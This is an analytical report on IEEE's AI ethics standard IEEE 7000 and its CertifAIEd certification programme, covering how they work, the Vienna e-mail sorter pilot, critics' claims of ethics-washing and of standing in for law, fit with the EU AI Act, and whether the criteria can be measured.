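# Criticisms of IEEE's AI Ethics Standards and Certification, and the Replies

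## How the standard and the certificate work, and the case for them

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the world's largest professional body for engineers. Its Standards Association writes technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi, and for some years has also worked on the ethics of technology. This report concerns two products of that work, IEEE 7000 and CertifAIEd. IEEE 7000, a standard from 2021, sets out a process for engineers to identify the ethical values that a planned system affects and turn them into design requirements. CertifAIEd is a voluntary programme that awards a mark to AI products that meet a set of ethical criteria. It also certifies professionals through a separate route.

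Critics object that such schemes shield companies from criticism, take the place of law, rest on criteria that nobody can measure, and miss the risks of the most capable AI systems. Most of the published criticism concerns IEEE's programme or voluntary certification in general. It rarely names Ali Hessami, the engineer who played a large part in both the standard and the certificate.

Hessami is a safety engineer and directs research at Vega Systems in London. He became technical editor of IEEE 7000 in 2017 and later its chair, according to IEEE.tv's biography, *Ali Hessami*. Annette Reilly was technical editor by the time the standard came out, and the front matter of the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), lists Hessami as chair. In November 2018 he also became vice chair and "process architect" of the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous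 and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), which wrote the criteria CertifAIEd uses. The date comes from a conference biography, CPDP's *Ali Hessami*. His recent work, including the book *Safer Agentic AI* with Nell Watson, is on AI agents.

### IEEE 7000: a process without a list of values

IEEE 7000 governs how a team works. Its use is wholly voluntary, and following it does not count as complying with any law, though European Commission researchers did examine IEEE's standards against the planned EU rules on AI in the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* (2023). There are five processes. They are easiest to follow through an example from Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*: an app that tracks where older customers are inside a fashion shop. (Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard and Till Winkler a member of its working group, so this is an insiders'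 account.)

The team starts with the context of use. It writes a "concept of operations", a broad outline of what the system will do, where and for whom. It also studies whether the idea is feasible.

Next it gathers the people the system would affect and asks them three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy. The utilitarian question is which values would gain or suffer if the system were used at scale. The question from virtue ethics is what long use would do to people's character. The question from duty ethics is which personal principles the team members think so important that society should keep them. Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question from that tradition. In three case studies, each participant's answers named 16 to 19 values on average, and students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up identified 54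 possible harms to values and 63 benefits.

The team then sorts the answers into clusters. Each cluster centres on a "core value", something people want for its own sake, such as privacy or (in the shop) helpfulness. The cluster also contains "value qualities", the concrete forms the value takes, such as quick access to a sales assistant. Analysts draw on law and philosophy to add what the answers leave out, since few customers will name everything that data protection law counts under privacy. Then executives and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters. They have to consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. The ranking is then checked against law and international guidelines. In the shop, that check could move privacy back above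 helpfulness, or at least high enough to keep the app lawful.

The third process turns each pair of core value and quality into an "ethical value requirement". For privacy and informed consent, one requirement is that users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and understandable to a layperson. Ideally, each requirement includes a threshold that someone can test later. Some requirements have nothing to do with software. For example, a help button in the app is useful only if the shop hires enough staff to respond to it.

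In risk-based design, the fourth process, the team lists the threats that could cause each requirement to fail and devises a "control" for each threat, which may be a technical feature or an organisational rule. Where health or security is at stake, or a regulator demands it, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and documents the risk that remains.

The last process is transparency management, which covers the record and how the organisation shares it. A "Value Register" uses numbered links to connect each value to its requirement and then to the control. An auditor can trace these links back to see why the team included a feature or left one out.

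The standard leaves the choice of values to project teams, stakeholders and the organisation's leaders, and its annex of typical ethical values is for information only (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). Press accounts sometimes get this wrong. Electronic Specifier's *How do you standardise AI ethics?*, for instance, described IEEE 7000 as "made up of four pillars" (transparency, accountability, bias and privacy), but those are the themes of CertifAIEd.

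The omission is deliberate. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that a ready-made list narrows what people notice, and they offer a small piece of evidence from the fashion shop. Students who had read a list of values that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical issue. A second group, who had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to elderly customers, identified helpfulness instead. Because the groups differed in both respects, the visit alone might explain the different answers.

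Because the standard leaves the values open, using it "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical", according to its own text. The outcome depends on the moral capabilities of the people who use it and on whether the organisation acts on what they find. The process also works best when the builders know where the system will be used. It is well suited to a care robot for a nursing home or a chat system for medical advice, but poorly suited to a general-purpose camera system or computer chip.

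Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams using the process spotted ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development does. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that it changed how one designs a system by 80 to 85 percent and said he would "definitely use it again". These figures come from the method's own developers, and they measure what teams noticed and how they worked, not whether the resulting products did less harm. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that when a telemedicine company adopted the method after settling its business purpose, management had limited willingness to change course.

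### CertifAIEd: from criteria to a mark

CertifAIEd assesses a particular product against values that IEEE has already chosen. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Certification is the next step, in which an independent body confirms the result in writing.

The requirements come in "criteria suites", and IEEE offers four for products. The transparency suite covers openness about choices in design and operation, and the accountability suite covers the principle that humans and organisations remain responsible for what their algorithms do. The algorithmic bias suite aims to prevent systematic errors with unfair outcomes, and the privacy suite aims to protect the private life and public identity of individuals and groups. The slides of a talk by Hessami (2024), *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation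 & Certification*, include a fifth suite, on responsible governance.

Expert volunteers built the suites by asking two things about each quality: what helps it along, and what works against it. The helpful factors are "drivers", the harmful ones "inhibitors". For accountability, 16 workshops produced five drivers and three inhibitors, which IEEE (2022) set out in a public specification. The drivers are:

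- sound governance in the organisation
- clarity about how the system operates
- human oversight
- informed users who can opt out or challenge a decision
- continued upkeep of the product's ethical profile

The three inhibitors are errors, missing records and "rubber stamping", which means following the letter of a requirement rather than its spirit, with just enough effort to conform or appear to. The specification links rubber stamping to ethics-washing, which means proclaiming ethical commitments for the sake of reputation, or to keep regulators away, without acting on them. The inhibitors in the transparency suite include worry about liability and the protection of trade secrets, so the designers considered why a firm might withhold information.

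Each factor then becomes a requirement with a list of evidence and a score. For human oversight, for example, the applicant must demonstrate that people can oversee the system throughout its life and intervene in it. The evidence includes a protocol for human intervention, another for "black box" situations, and management's sign-off on the intended use and its risks. By default, scores run from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually a pass. More requirements apply as the stakes rise, from the smallest subset for a low-impact product to the full set for one that is likely to harm people's health, safety, privacy or welfare. The specification is not itself an IEEE standard, and it includes a warning that a certificate becomes less effective over time unless someone updates it.

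IEEE's flyer *AI Ethics Certification* describes a four-step procedure. First, in the enquiry, an assessor and the applicant agree on the product to be assessed, the scope, the timetable and the budget. Second, in ethical profiling, they work out which human values the product affects and how strongly, and this profile determines which suites apply. Third, in the assessment, the assessor provides the criteria, and the applicant collects evidence, gets feedback on it and writes everything up in a file called the "Case for Ethics". The format resembles the safety case, the structured argument that engineers in railways and nuclear power submit to show that a system is acceptably safe. Finally, an authorised certifier independently reviews the file, writes a report, issues the certificate, grants the mark and enters the product in a register.

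So the assessor works closely with the applicant, and the scheme's independence depends mainly on the certifier. Assessors are individuals, and IEEE's public list of them, the IEEE Standards Association's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd*, had about 300 names in July 2026. A little under half were lead assessors, including Hessami. The IEEE Standards Association told trainees that candidates took a course, passed an exam, submitted a written case for their competence and had an interview with a review panel. Certifiers can be outside companies, such as the German testing firm TÜV SÜD, which announced its first CertifAIEd certificate in October 2024, for the Austrian logistics start-up Digicust.

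There is less information about cost. IEEE gives 1,083 euros as the typical cost of training for the professional certificate. The flyer lists no prices for product certification, but it includes the budget on the agenda for the first meeting with the applicant. This suggests that the applicant pays, as is usual in commercial certification.

### Vienna's e-mail sorter

The programme's first real-world test was at Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the City of Vienna. Its energy company receives more than 1,000 customer e-mails a day, and someone had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories. This took under 30 seconds per message but filled one person's entire working day. The group trained a classifier on several hundred thousand old e-mails to do the sorting. A person then reads every message, decides what to do and replies.

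Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the group, described the certification in the IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*. A panel of five IEEE experts heard a detailed account of the system, then rated how likely it was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. The overall rating was low risk, so only part of the most relevant suite, accountability, applied. That part had 43 criteria, ranging from error analysis to the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference".

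The utility answered with a 150-page Case for Ethics containing technical documentation, screenshots, meeting minutes and organisation charts. According to slides by Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, the utility described the system and compiled the file ("quite some work", in the German notes), while IEEE led the risk rating, the choice of suite and the evaluation. Neither account of this pilot mentions a separate certifier or any test that the panel ran on the software.

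IEEE commented on all 43 criteria, stating how far the system met each one and suggesting improvements, and confirmed that the file justified certification. The certificate therefore shows only that IEEE's experts, reviewing documents, were satisfied with the accountability of one low-risk e-mail sorter. It does not cover the other three suites. The public announcement was broader. *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (IEEE Standards Association, 2021) describes Vienna as the first city in the world to earn the mark.

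### The proponents' case

Hessami's 2024 talk makes the fullest case for the standard and the certificate. He begins by arguing that nobody can fully foresee what systems that learn and act on their own will do, and that they can undermine human rights and ethical values, so he calls for a "Precautionary Approach". On its own, this is a weak argument for a voluntary certificate, because a legal duty to check these systems would serve precaution at least as well.

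His next point, more specific to certification, is that scrutiny by people who are both independent and competent "demonstrates verified Duty of Care", meaning the organisation can show that it took reasonable steps and that someone else checked. He adds that the same scrutiny finds shortfalls as well as strengths. Vienna supports at least that claim, since the utility passed and still received a list of things to improve.

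Another argument for the programme is that it adds structure. Hessami's stated aim was to develop "SMART" criteria (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) for ethical properties, under the heading "From Principles to Practice". This is probably the best part of the case. Over 80 institutions had published lists of values for technology by the time Spiekermann and Winkler wrote, and an engineer can't do much with the word "accountability". But an engineer can act on a request for a protocol that lets a named person stop the system, and an assessor can check whether the protocol exists. Hessami concludes from this that certification is a basis for public trust in products and services.

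Others at IEEE make practical arguments for certification. Clara Neppel, who runs its European operations, stressed in the Vienna slides that the effort of an assessment is proportionate to the product's risks and rewards. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* adds that small and mid-size companies often lack the ethics expertise that large ones have in-house. When IEEE announced the Vienna mark, it presented certification as useful "in the absence of or as a complement to" enforced regulation, a more modest position than critics sometimes attribute to such schemes. The first benefit promised in the flyer for applicants, by contrast, is to "project an image of responsibility", and the second is lower liability.

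Hessami's slides contain no data on how certified products behave afterwards, and without such data a certificate could mislead in two ways. Researchers who study organisations call it symbol-substance decoupling when a product is certified as meeting the criteria but does not meet them. In means-ends decoupling, the product does meet the criteria, but meeting them does not achieve the certificate's purpose. In Vienna, the first would have happened if the file had described a human reading every e-mail after the staff had quietly stopped. The second would have happened if all 43 answers were true but a customer whose complaint went astray was no better off for it. A careful certifier has a fair chance of catching the first, but the second is harder to catch from inside the scheme because a reviewer who checks evidence against criteria has to take the criteria as given.

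## The charge that voluntary certification gives companies cover and stands in for law

Early criticism of IEEE's certification programme, ECPAIS, came from inside IEEE's own ethics work. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, disavowed the programme on Twitter in October 2018, the month it launched. He sat on the law committee of IEEE's Global Initiative, a community of roughly 800 people that had come up with the ideas for the IEEE 7000 family of standards. He called the offer of an ethical certification "as dangerous as it is premature". IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, then put his objections to two people who defended the programme.

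Calo argued that "you simply cannot certify ethics", and that pretending to do so "gives cover" to organisations that would rather not deal with AI's real effects on society. He added that companies had tried certification for decades in privacy, with poor results. His criticism rested on the view that self-regulation appeals to companies because it makes real regulation look unnecessary, and that society should instead set the limits on AI through law.

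John Havens, the Global Initiative's executive director, replied that ECPAIS was not a self-certification scheme. That was true, since a third party would judge each applicant, but it didn't answer Calo's comparison, because the failed certifiers he had in mind were third parties too. Calo cited one of them, the privacy certifier TRUSTe, as a warning, and IAPP used the same company as a comparison when it explained IEEE's plan to its readers.

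He also said that "ethics" here meant accountability more than morals or cultural values. A company would ask whether it was building what it had said it would, and how it could spot unintended harm sooner. This concedes a good deal to Calo. The objection that nobody can certify ethics in the ordinary sense matters less if the certification only checks oversight and record-keeping, which an auditor could plausibly do. But the defence works only if the public also understands that the certification is this narrow.

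IEEE now makes a much wider claim to the public than Havens's definition does. It calls CertifAIEd "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". The IEEE Standards Association promises on its sales page to assess a product's "ethicality", and in its flyer it tells applicants that the mark indicates to people that the product "supports their autonomy and freedoms". The assessments also go beyond Havens's definition, since the Vienna panel rated the e-mail sorter against 26 values, including dignity. The sales page also has the more guarded phrase "demonstrating the consideration of human values", which is close to what Havens described, because a company can consider a value without honouring it. But a customer who sees the mark is unlikely to draw that distinction.

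Havens said that certification and regulation were compatible and that policy often refers to standards. Matthew Stender, a technology ethicist in Berlin who worked with the initiative's group on algorithmic bias, said that without standards, policymakers have to write rules from scratch. Calo proposed regulation instead, as in health, energy, finance, agriculture and transport. Stender responded that he had seen no workable way to regulate technology companies as utilities across borders. He added that trade secret law and the treatment of code as speech constrained American regulators.

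Stender's argument for writing standards is good, but it is weaker as a case for selling a mark, because lawmakers can borrow published criteria whether or not anyone issues certificates against them. Calo feared that certification would crowd out law, but voluntary schemes did not prevent legislation in the EU, which adopted its AI Act in 2024, less than three years after Vienna earned the first mark. They may still have weakened the case for legislation elsewhere, but neither side offered evidence on that.

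Law may also leave gaps. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) groups the AI Act with the IEEE 7000 series among instruments that often lack enforceable controls over how teams build and run their systems. Catapang proposes measurable thresholds that would automatically block a release. The paper includes a plan for testing them but no results yet. Catapang uses "enforceable" in an engineering sense, which leaves out the difference that mattered to Calo, namely that a company can ignore IEEE 7000 without penalty.

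### Privacy seals and environmental certificates

Calo cited two cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as evidence. The FTC took action against TRUSTe for deceiving consumers by not carrying out annual re-certifications, and in 2010 it reached a similar settlement with ControlScan, which certified websites' privacy and security. "I draw the lesson that this is a bad model", he told IAPP.

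The TRUSTe case is an example of symbol-substance decoupling in which the certifier was at fault, which is awkward for anyone who relies on third-party review as the safeguard. But the two enforcement cases alone do not show how the websites carrying the seals treated people's data. There is some reason to expect that they treated it badly, because a seal is most useful to a company that strangers have no other reason to trust, so a voluntary scheme with lax checks can attract the applicants who most need cover. The cases came to light because a regulator had the power to punish deception. This fits Calo's preference for law, but it also fits Havens's picture if regulators use the law to police the certifier.

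Environmental certification has a better record. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) summarises research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Certified companies were more likely to have real environmental management practices, and companies with those practices performed better environmentally. The paper also cites similar evidence for the ISO 9000 standards on quality management.

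These findings are correlations, and well-run companies may be the ones that apply for certification. The research links certification to practice and practice to performance separately, which does not prove that certification itself reduced pollution. ISO 14001 also covers how an organisation manages itself, while CertifAIEd's product route examines one product at a time. Still, the research counts against Calo's broadest conclusion, because certification has sometimes accompanied better environmental practices. Much therefore depends on how a scheme works.

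### How CertifAIEd compares with the conditions for a good scheme

In an IEEE journal article, Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven AI certification programmes and proposals, including ECPAIS, which IEEE was still building. IEEE had not yet decided whether an auditor would verify applications, and the reviewers expected developers to follow the programme's recommendations "in a checklist fashion". They listed what ECPAIS would need but gave no final verdict, and they also drew more general conditions from research on certification. The table compares the main requirements with CertifAIEd as IEEE now describes it.

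| Condition | CertifAIEd |
|---|---|
| *For ECPAIS:* consumer demand or a required audit | A separate certifier reviews the file before granting the full mark |
| Distinct marks for transparency, accountability and bias | The criteria suites are distinct, but IEEE's flyer describes a single mark |
| Attention to where and how the system operates | Ethical profiling does this for each product |
| Expertise in certification | About 300 authorised assessors, plus testing firms such as TÜV SÜD |
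| *For any scheme:* continuous assessment | The flyer's four steps end with the mark and the register |
| Assessors who use their own evidence as well as the applicant's | The applicant collects and submits the evidence |
| A high cost for failing | The flyer mentions no publicity for failures |

CertifAIEd has therefore dealt with the most open question in 2021, whether anyone independent would check. It does less well on the conditions that affect whether certification gives companies cover. Vienna's sorter was assessed on only part of the accountability suite, yet nothing in the flyer indicates that its mark would differ from that of a product assessed on all four suites. A company that fails is also hard to tell apart from the many that never applied, so failing does it little harm.

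The lack of a repeat check matters most, because repeat checks are where TRUSTe failed. According to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*, IEEE described its product certification as assessing whether a tool "continuously aligns" with legal principles such as those of the AI Act. The IEEE Standards Association's promotional article *Why the Consideration of Ethical AI Matters* mentions "ongoing monitoring". Neither article explains who rechecks a product after certification, or how often.

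The 2021 review also contradicts itself, which matters if it is cited as an endorsement. Cihon and colleagues rate third-party certification of AI systems "medium" in the text but "high" in their table for symbol-substance coupling, meaning how well certificates match reality. The text is the better guide because it gives reasons. Outside assessors can check a company's claims, but assessment and enforcement can both fall short in practice. Either rating is above the "low" given to self-certification, so Havens's distinction has some support.

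The reviewers treat ethics-washing as a kind of symbol-substance decoupling and argue that accurate certification could reduce it. This seems right, but an accurate certificate can also provide cover. Suppose a company earns the mark for a harmless e-mail sorter and displays it on a home page that also advertises a hiring tool nobody has assessed. Every statement in the file may be true, but the company still gets cover if visitors assume the assessors examined the hiring tool too. A stricter check of the sorter would not correct that assumption.

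### What IEEE promises buyers

IEEE's own marketing widens that gap. In an article making the business case for certification, the IEEE Standards Association states that "Certified organizations experience fewer AI-related incidents", although the programme certifies products and individual professionals, not organizations. It cites no figures or study for this claim. The only certified product the article mentions is Vienna's sorter, whose output a person reads anyway.

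To support the claim, IEEE would need to compare the number of incidents at companies with certified products and at similar companies without them. The comparison would also have to account for risk, because low-risk products rarely cause incidents, certified or not. IEEE reports no such comparison, so for now the claim is advertising without evidence behind it.

A comparison would also need enough certified products. IEEE keeps a public register of them, and the programme has about 300 assessors, but only two certificates have been publicly described in much detail, Vienna's from 2021 and Digicust's from 2024. Digicust sells software that automates customs clearance. TÜV SÜD's assessment took about a year and covered technical as well as ethical aspects. If the lack of public accounts means that few products have been certified, the mark has so far given cover to few companies and can't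 have improved many products.

The promise to reduce liability has somewhat more support. The IEEE Standards Association says in the flyer that a certificate demonstrates "proactive measures" if something unforeseen happens. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might well consider that evidence, but it falls far short of legal protection. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, raises the idea of "liability safe harbors" that would protect certified AI systems from some legal claims, but only if legislation creates them. The certification file could also hurt a company in court if it records a risk that the company knew about and did not address.

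NTIA also says that trust in a certificate depends mainly on transparency and clear measures. Its model is Energy Star, the American label for appliances that meet strict limits on energy use. CertifAIEd is partly transparent. IEEE has published specifications for its suites but treats the assessment criteria and training material as intellectual property that its partners license.

By 2026 IEEE was also offering a lesser mark, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A licensed assessor carries out "a basic review" and submits it to a register, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*. The company pays 499 dollars a year for the listing, and the assessor's licence normally costs 999 dollars a year. Upgrading to full certification costs 2,999 dollars, minus the listing fee.

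IEEE warns that these assessments do not meet the requirements for full certification, and the published steps include no review by a separate certifier. Yet IEEE lists among the benefits that the mark "Proves company dedication to ethical AI". Of everything IEEE sells under the CertifAIEd name, these assessments come closest to what Calo feared. In their defence, they give small firms a cheap way to begin, and some firms may go on to the full assessment. But a buyer who sees the logo would have to know the programme well to realise that it means less than full certification.

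### Who wrote the criteria, and who earns from them

Another worry about self-regulation is that industry writes its own rules. When ECPAIS began, only organisations that paid for IEEE's advanced corporate membership could join. IAPP reported that governments and civil society groups could also take part "as long as they pay up". The programme's chair, Meeri Haataja, was also chief executive of the company Saidot. She called ECPAIS "industry-driven" in *How certification promotes responsible innovation in the algorithmic age*, and meant this as a point in its favour. She argued that certification would put market pressure on organisations that avoid the hard work of protecting people's data and rights.

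IEEE now says it designed CertifAIEd with input from "global stakeholders" through "an open process", but that entry fee limited who could take part. However, the fee doesn't show what participants did, and the criteria don't seem written to suit companies. In the criteria, rubber stamping counts as a threat to accountability, and concern about liability counts as a threat to transparency.

The programme's business model raises a separate problem, because firms that compete for clients have a reason to be accommodating. In an earlier description of the model, the IEEE Standards Association planned for partner firms to license its material and sell training, assessment and certification at their own prices. IEEE asked for "a separation" between training and assessment within a firm. But the same page advertised advice on meeting ethical goals, the formal assessment, and preparation of the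 certification documents, so some assessors may have helped to write the case they were judging. The independent certifier is the main protection against this. IEEE's division of roles at least avoids an arrangement that Cihon and colleagues criticised in a Danish labelling scheme, where one body that depended on certification fees set the criteria, reviewed the applications and ran the audits.

Critics have made a similar complaint about official European standards for AI, which come from a body other than IEEE. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, told the European Ombudsman that "a few large companies" dominated the committee drafting them. The European Commission replied that it is reasonable for industry to take an active part, because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. The Commission also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society,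 public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The questionnaire does not settle the matter, because the Commission holds no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the campaigners were asking for consultants to name their clients.

Because those European standards have legal force, they do face public checks that do not apply to IEEE's criteria. Anyone can comment on a draft, the Commission reviews the final text, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

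### The mark's standing under the EU's AI Act

That legal force is a "presumption of conformity". A company that follows a harmonised standard counts as complying with the part of the law the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission explained in its reply that it must first request the standard from one of three recognised European organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. The organisation drafts the standard, the Commission assesses it, and the presumption begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites it.

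IEEE is not one of the three, and CertifAIEd has not been through this process, so the mark creates no presumption. At the time of the reply to the Ombudsman's September 2025 questions, the Official Journal had not cited any standard for the AI Act, and the drafting was running late. Companies could not get reassurance from the official route either, which may help explain the appeal of a voluntary mark.

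Havens was right that policy often refers to standards, but a standard must fit the law closely, not just cover similar topics, before following it counts as compliance. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to see whether it met the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because it found that the two differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in what their management systems were for.

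IEEE's marketing blurs the distinction between certification and legal compliance. An earlier programme page called CertifAIEd "compatible with upcoming regulations such as the EU AI Act", which is defensible, since assembling a Case for Ethics could well help a company prepare for the Act. The current sales page says the programme demonstrates "compliance with regulatory mandates", which claims too much in the case of the AI Act. A company with the mark that sells a high-risk system in the EU still has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and a regulator can find that it does not.

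## Whether the criteria can be measured

A certificate should mean the same thing whoever awards it, and that depends on how exactly assessors can apply the criteria. Hessami put "SMART" criteria, which have to be measurable, first among the programme's objectives. Sarah Spiekermann, the vice-chair of IEEE 7000, is less hopeful about measurement. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), she and Winkler listed "the difficulty in measuring the ethicality of a system" as a challenge. In *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2021), she wrote, "Ethical success cannot be measured precisely".

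Her first reason is that nobody can record what did not happen, such as a security breach that good design prevented. Her second is that goodness has no exact measure. Even with Wikipedia, she says, one can only assume that it promotes knowledge. The first reason is easier to answer than the second, because safety engineers can compare accident rates across many similar systems and estimate how many accidents a design prevented. But that takes many products and good records, which CertifAIEd does not yet seem to have.

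Hessami and Spiekermann could both be right. An assessor may be able to measure whether a company keeps logs, or whether someone can stop the system, without being able to measure how much good the system does. SMART criteria would then help against symbol-substance decoupling, where a product does not really meet the criteria, but would do little about means-ends decoupling, where it meets them without achieving their purpose. Even helping with the first problem requires criteria that different assessors would apply in the same way.

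### The European Commission's review

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, carried out the fullest outside test. Its researchers read five IEEE standards, some still drafts, and the accountability, transparency and bias suites. They assessed how far these eight documents could help companies comply with the AI Act, which was also a draft at the time.

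Two experts read each document separately, using a shared questionnaire that covered, among other things, how detailed the document was and how easily an outside body could test whether a company complied with it. They then met and agreed on a joint verdict and on a score from 0 to 1 for each article of the draft Act that the document mainly dealt with. The score was roughly the breadth of coverage multiplied by its depth, and 1 meant full coverage in the best possible detail. Because breadth and depth are multiplied, a document that covered three quarters of an article in three quarters of the ideal detail would score only 0.56.

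The table gives the scores for IEEE 7000 and the three suites. A dash means that the reviewers gave no score.

| Subject in the draft AI Act | IEEE 7000 | Accountability suite | Transparency suite | Bias suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Data | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Transparency to users | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
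| Human oversight | – | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Quality management | – | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The transparency suite scored only 0.38 on transparency, barely more than IEEE 7000, which has a much wider subject. This is partly because the Act's article is mostly about what a company must tell a system's users, while the suite also covers matters such as trade secrets and fear of liability. The reviewers similarly complained that about half of the accountability suite's criteria either did not apply directly to the Act's requirements or were repetitive, abstract or unspecific. The bias suite's 0.25 on data is harder to excuse, since skewed training data is one of the main sources of bias in AI systems.

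The reviewers' written comments are more informative about measurability than their scores. For the accountability suite, they thought an assessor could verify the evidence on IEEE's list, but the scale for judging it appeared "subjective and up to individual evaluators". In the transparency suite, they pointed to words such as "appropriate", "adequate", "right mechanism" and "well communicated", and found little guidance on how to assign a score. They thought the bias suite needed more direct measurement, and wanted IEEE to explain how to choose a measure of bias and how much bias should trigger an intervention.

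The reviewers judged IEEE 7000 more favorably. They found that a company could demonstrate compliance "in an unproblematic manner", because the standard specifies the evidence in detail and makes each ethical requirement traceable. Compliance is easier to demonstrate partly because an auditor only has to confirm that the team carried out the process and kept the records, not grade how ethical the result is.

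The review is limited evidence against the suites. It judged how well they fitted a draft law, so a low score may only mean that a suite covers things the law does not. The suites also date from December 2019, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act. The JRC warned readers not to rely on the scores alone. It did not publish how much the two experts' scores differed before they met, so readers cannot tell how much the scores depended on who gave them.

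### IEEE's later assessment process

After the JRC's experts had finished reading, IEEE released the profiling and assessment process that CertifAIEd now uses. The JRC noted the release in its report, said the process could deal with some of the problems, and suggested a future review of the complete material.

The new process meets one of the JRC's requests, for a way to match the criteria to a particular system. But profiling determines which requirements apply, while the complaint about subjectivity was about how to score the evidence for them. The best public evidence on scoring is the transparency specification that IEEE published in 2022, with Hessami as technical editor. It still includes phrases such as "adequate transparency in user documents" and "reasonable and proportionate information".

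In IEEE's defence, the specification sets out only the top of three levels. The lower levels may be more exact, and assessors may learn from their training how to apply them. The JRC found the third level of the accountability suite more detailed, but much of it was "instructive", IEEE's term for recommended rather than mandatory.

### One requirement, from wording to verdict

One transparency requirement is that users can challenge a decision by an AI system "effectively and efficiently". It is mandatory, even for products in the lowest risk category. The evidence IEEE lists for it is a "mechanism for user to challenge AIS decision" (AIS stands for autonomous intelligent system). This description omits "effectively and efficiently", the words that give the requirement most of its meaning.

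Suppose a bank uses an AI system to turn down loan applications. Rejected applicants can appeal through a web form, and an employee replies within 30 days. The employee can overturn the decision but hardly ever does. One assessor sees that an appeal process exists, a human runs it and everyone gets an answer. She gives it a 3, "meets baseline requirements", which is normally a pass. Another assessor thinks a month is too long for someone trying to buy a flat, and suspects that an employee who nearly always agrees with the system is not really reviewing anything. He gives it a 2, "needs improvement".

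Both are competent, and the specification gives no basis for deciding which is wrong. It sets no deadline for a reply, although the T in SMART stands for "time-bound". It also doesn't specify what powers the reviewer must have or how an assessor should tell a real review from a token one.

Assessors can also disagree at the next step. The requirement belongs to a group of three, along with telling users that they are dealing with an AI system and letting them opt out. The group gets one overall score, which IEEE describes only as an "aggregate". If the stricter assessor gives the bank 4, 4 and 2, it passes when the overall score is the average, 3.3, but fails when it is the lowest of the three. Assessors also record whether there are any "critical findings", which might include the slow appeals, but the assessor has to decide whether slowness is critical.

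IEEE could tighten the wording, for example by requiring a reply within ten working days from someone with the power to overturn the decision. There is a fair argument against doing this in a general document, because ten days may be fine for a loan but far too long for a patient whom a hospital's system has put at the back of the queue. IEEE instead adapts the general suites to each sector, and Hessami's slides show health, mobility and financial services as examples. It also allows a higher pass mark where the risk is greater. This approach is sensible, but it means that any measurable criteria are in the sector versions, and the general suite cannot be judged SMART by itself.

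Other requirements in the specification are already close to measurable. One requires the system to log its output for every input and periodically send the logs to a central server for audit. An assessor could feed in a hundred inputs and count the entries. A mandatory requirement under "concern with liability" is far from measurable. It reads "presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", but the evidence for it is an absence of court cases. Read literally, it requires a company to have lawsuits and prove that it has none. IEEE presumably meant to require the absence of such cases. Even then, the requirement is a poor measure of openness, because a company that hides problems well may never face a lawsuit about them.

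A stricter approach is possible for some properties. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), a testing company, describes an audit catalogue that sets minimum performance levels according to risk and includes statistical tests of the system on independently sampled data. IEEE's transparency specification includes a system's accuracy in the evidence it lists but sets no minimum. Such tests would settle many arguments about whether a system works as claimed, but they would help much less with the bank's appeals, where the assessors agree on the facts and differ on what is good enough.

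### Whether assessors agree in practice

The bank example is invented, and real assessors might differ less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines inter-rater reliability as the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. No study of it among CertifAIEd assessors has been found, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of assessment.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of AI security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. Of 30 ratings, they agreed exactly on 18 and were one level apart on 11. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much credit near misses received.

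That is respectable agreement, but a difference of one level on IEEE's scale can separate a 2 from a 3, and so a fail from a pass. The assessors disagreed most when a document described a practice but they had nothing separate to inspect, such as an automatic check that enforced the practice. A Case for Ethics contains a good deal of documentary evidence of this kind. Vienna's, for example, includes meeting minutes.

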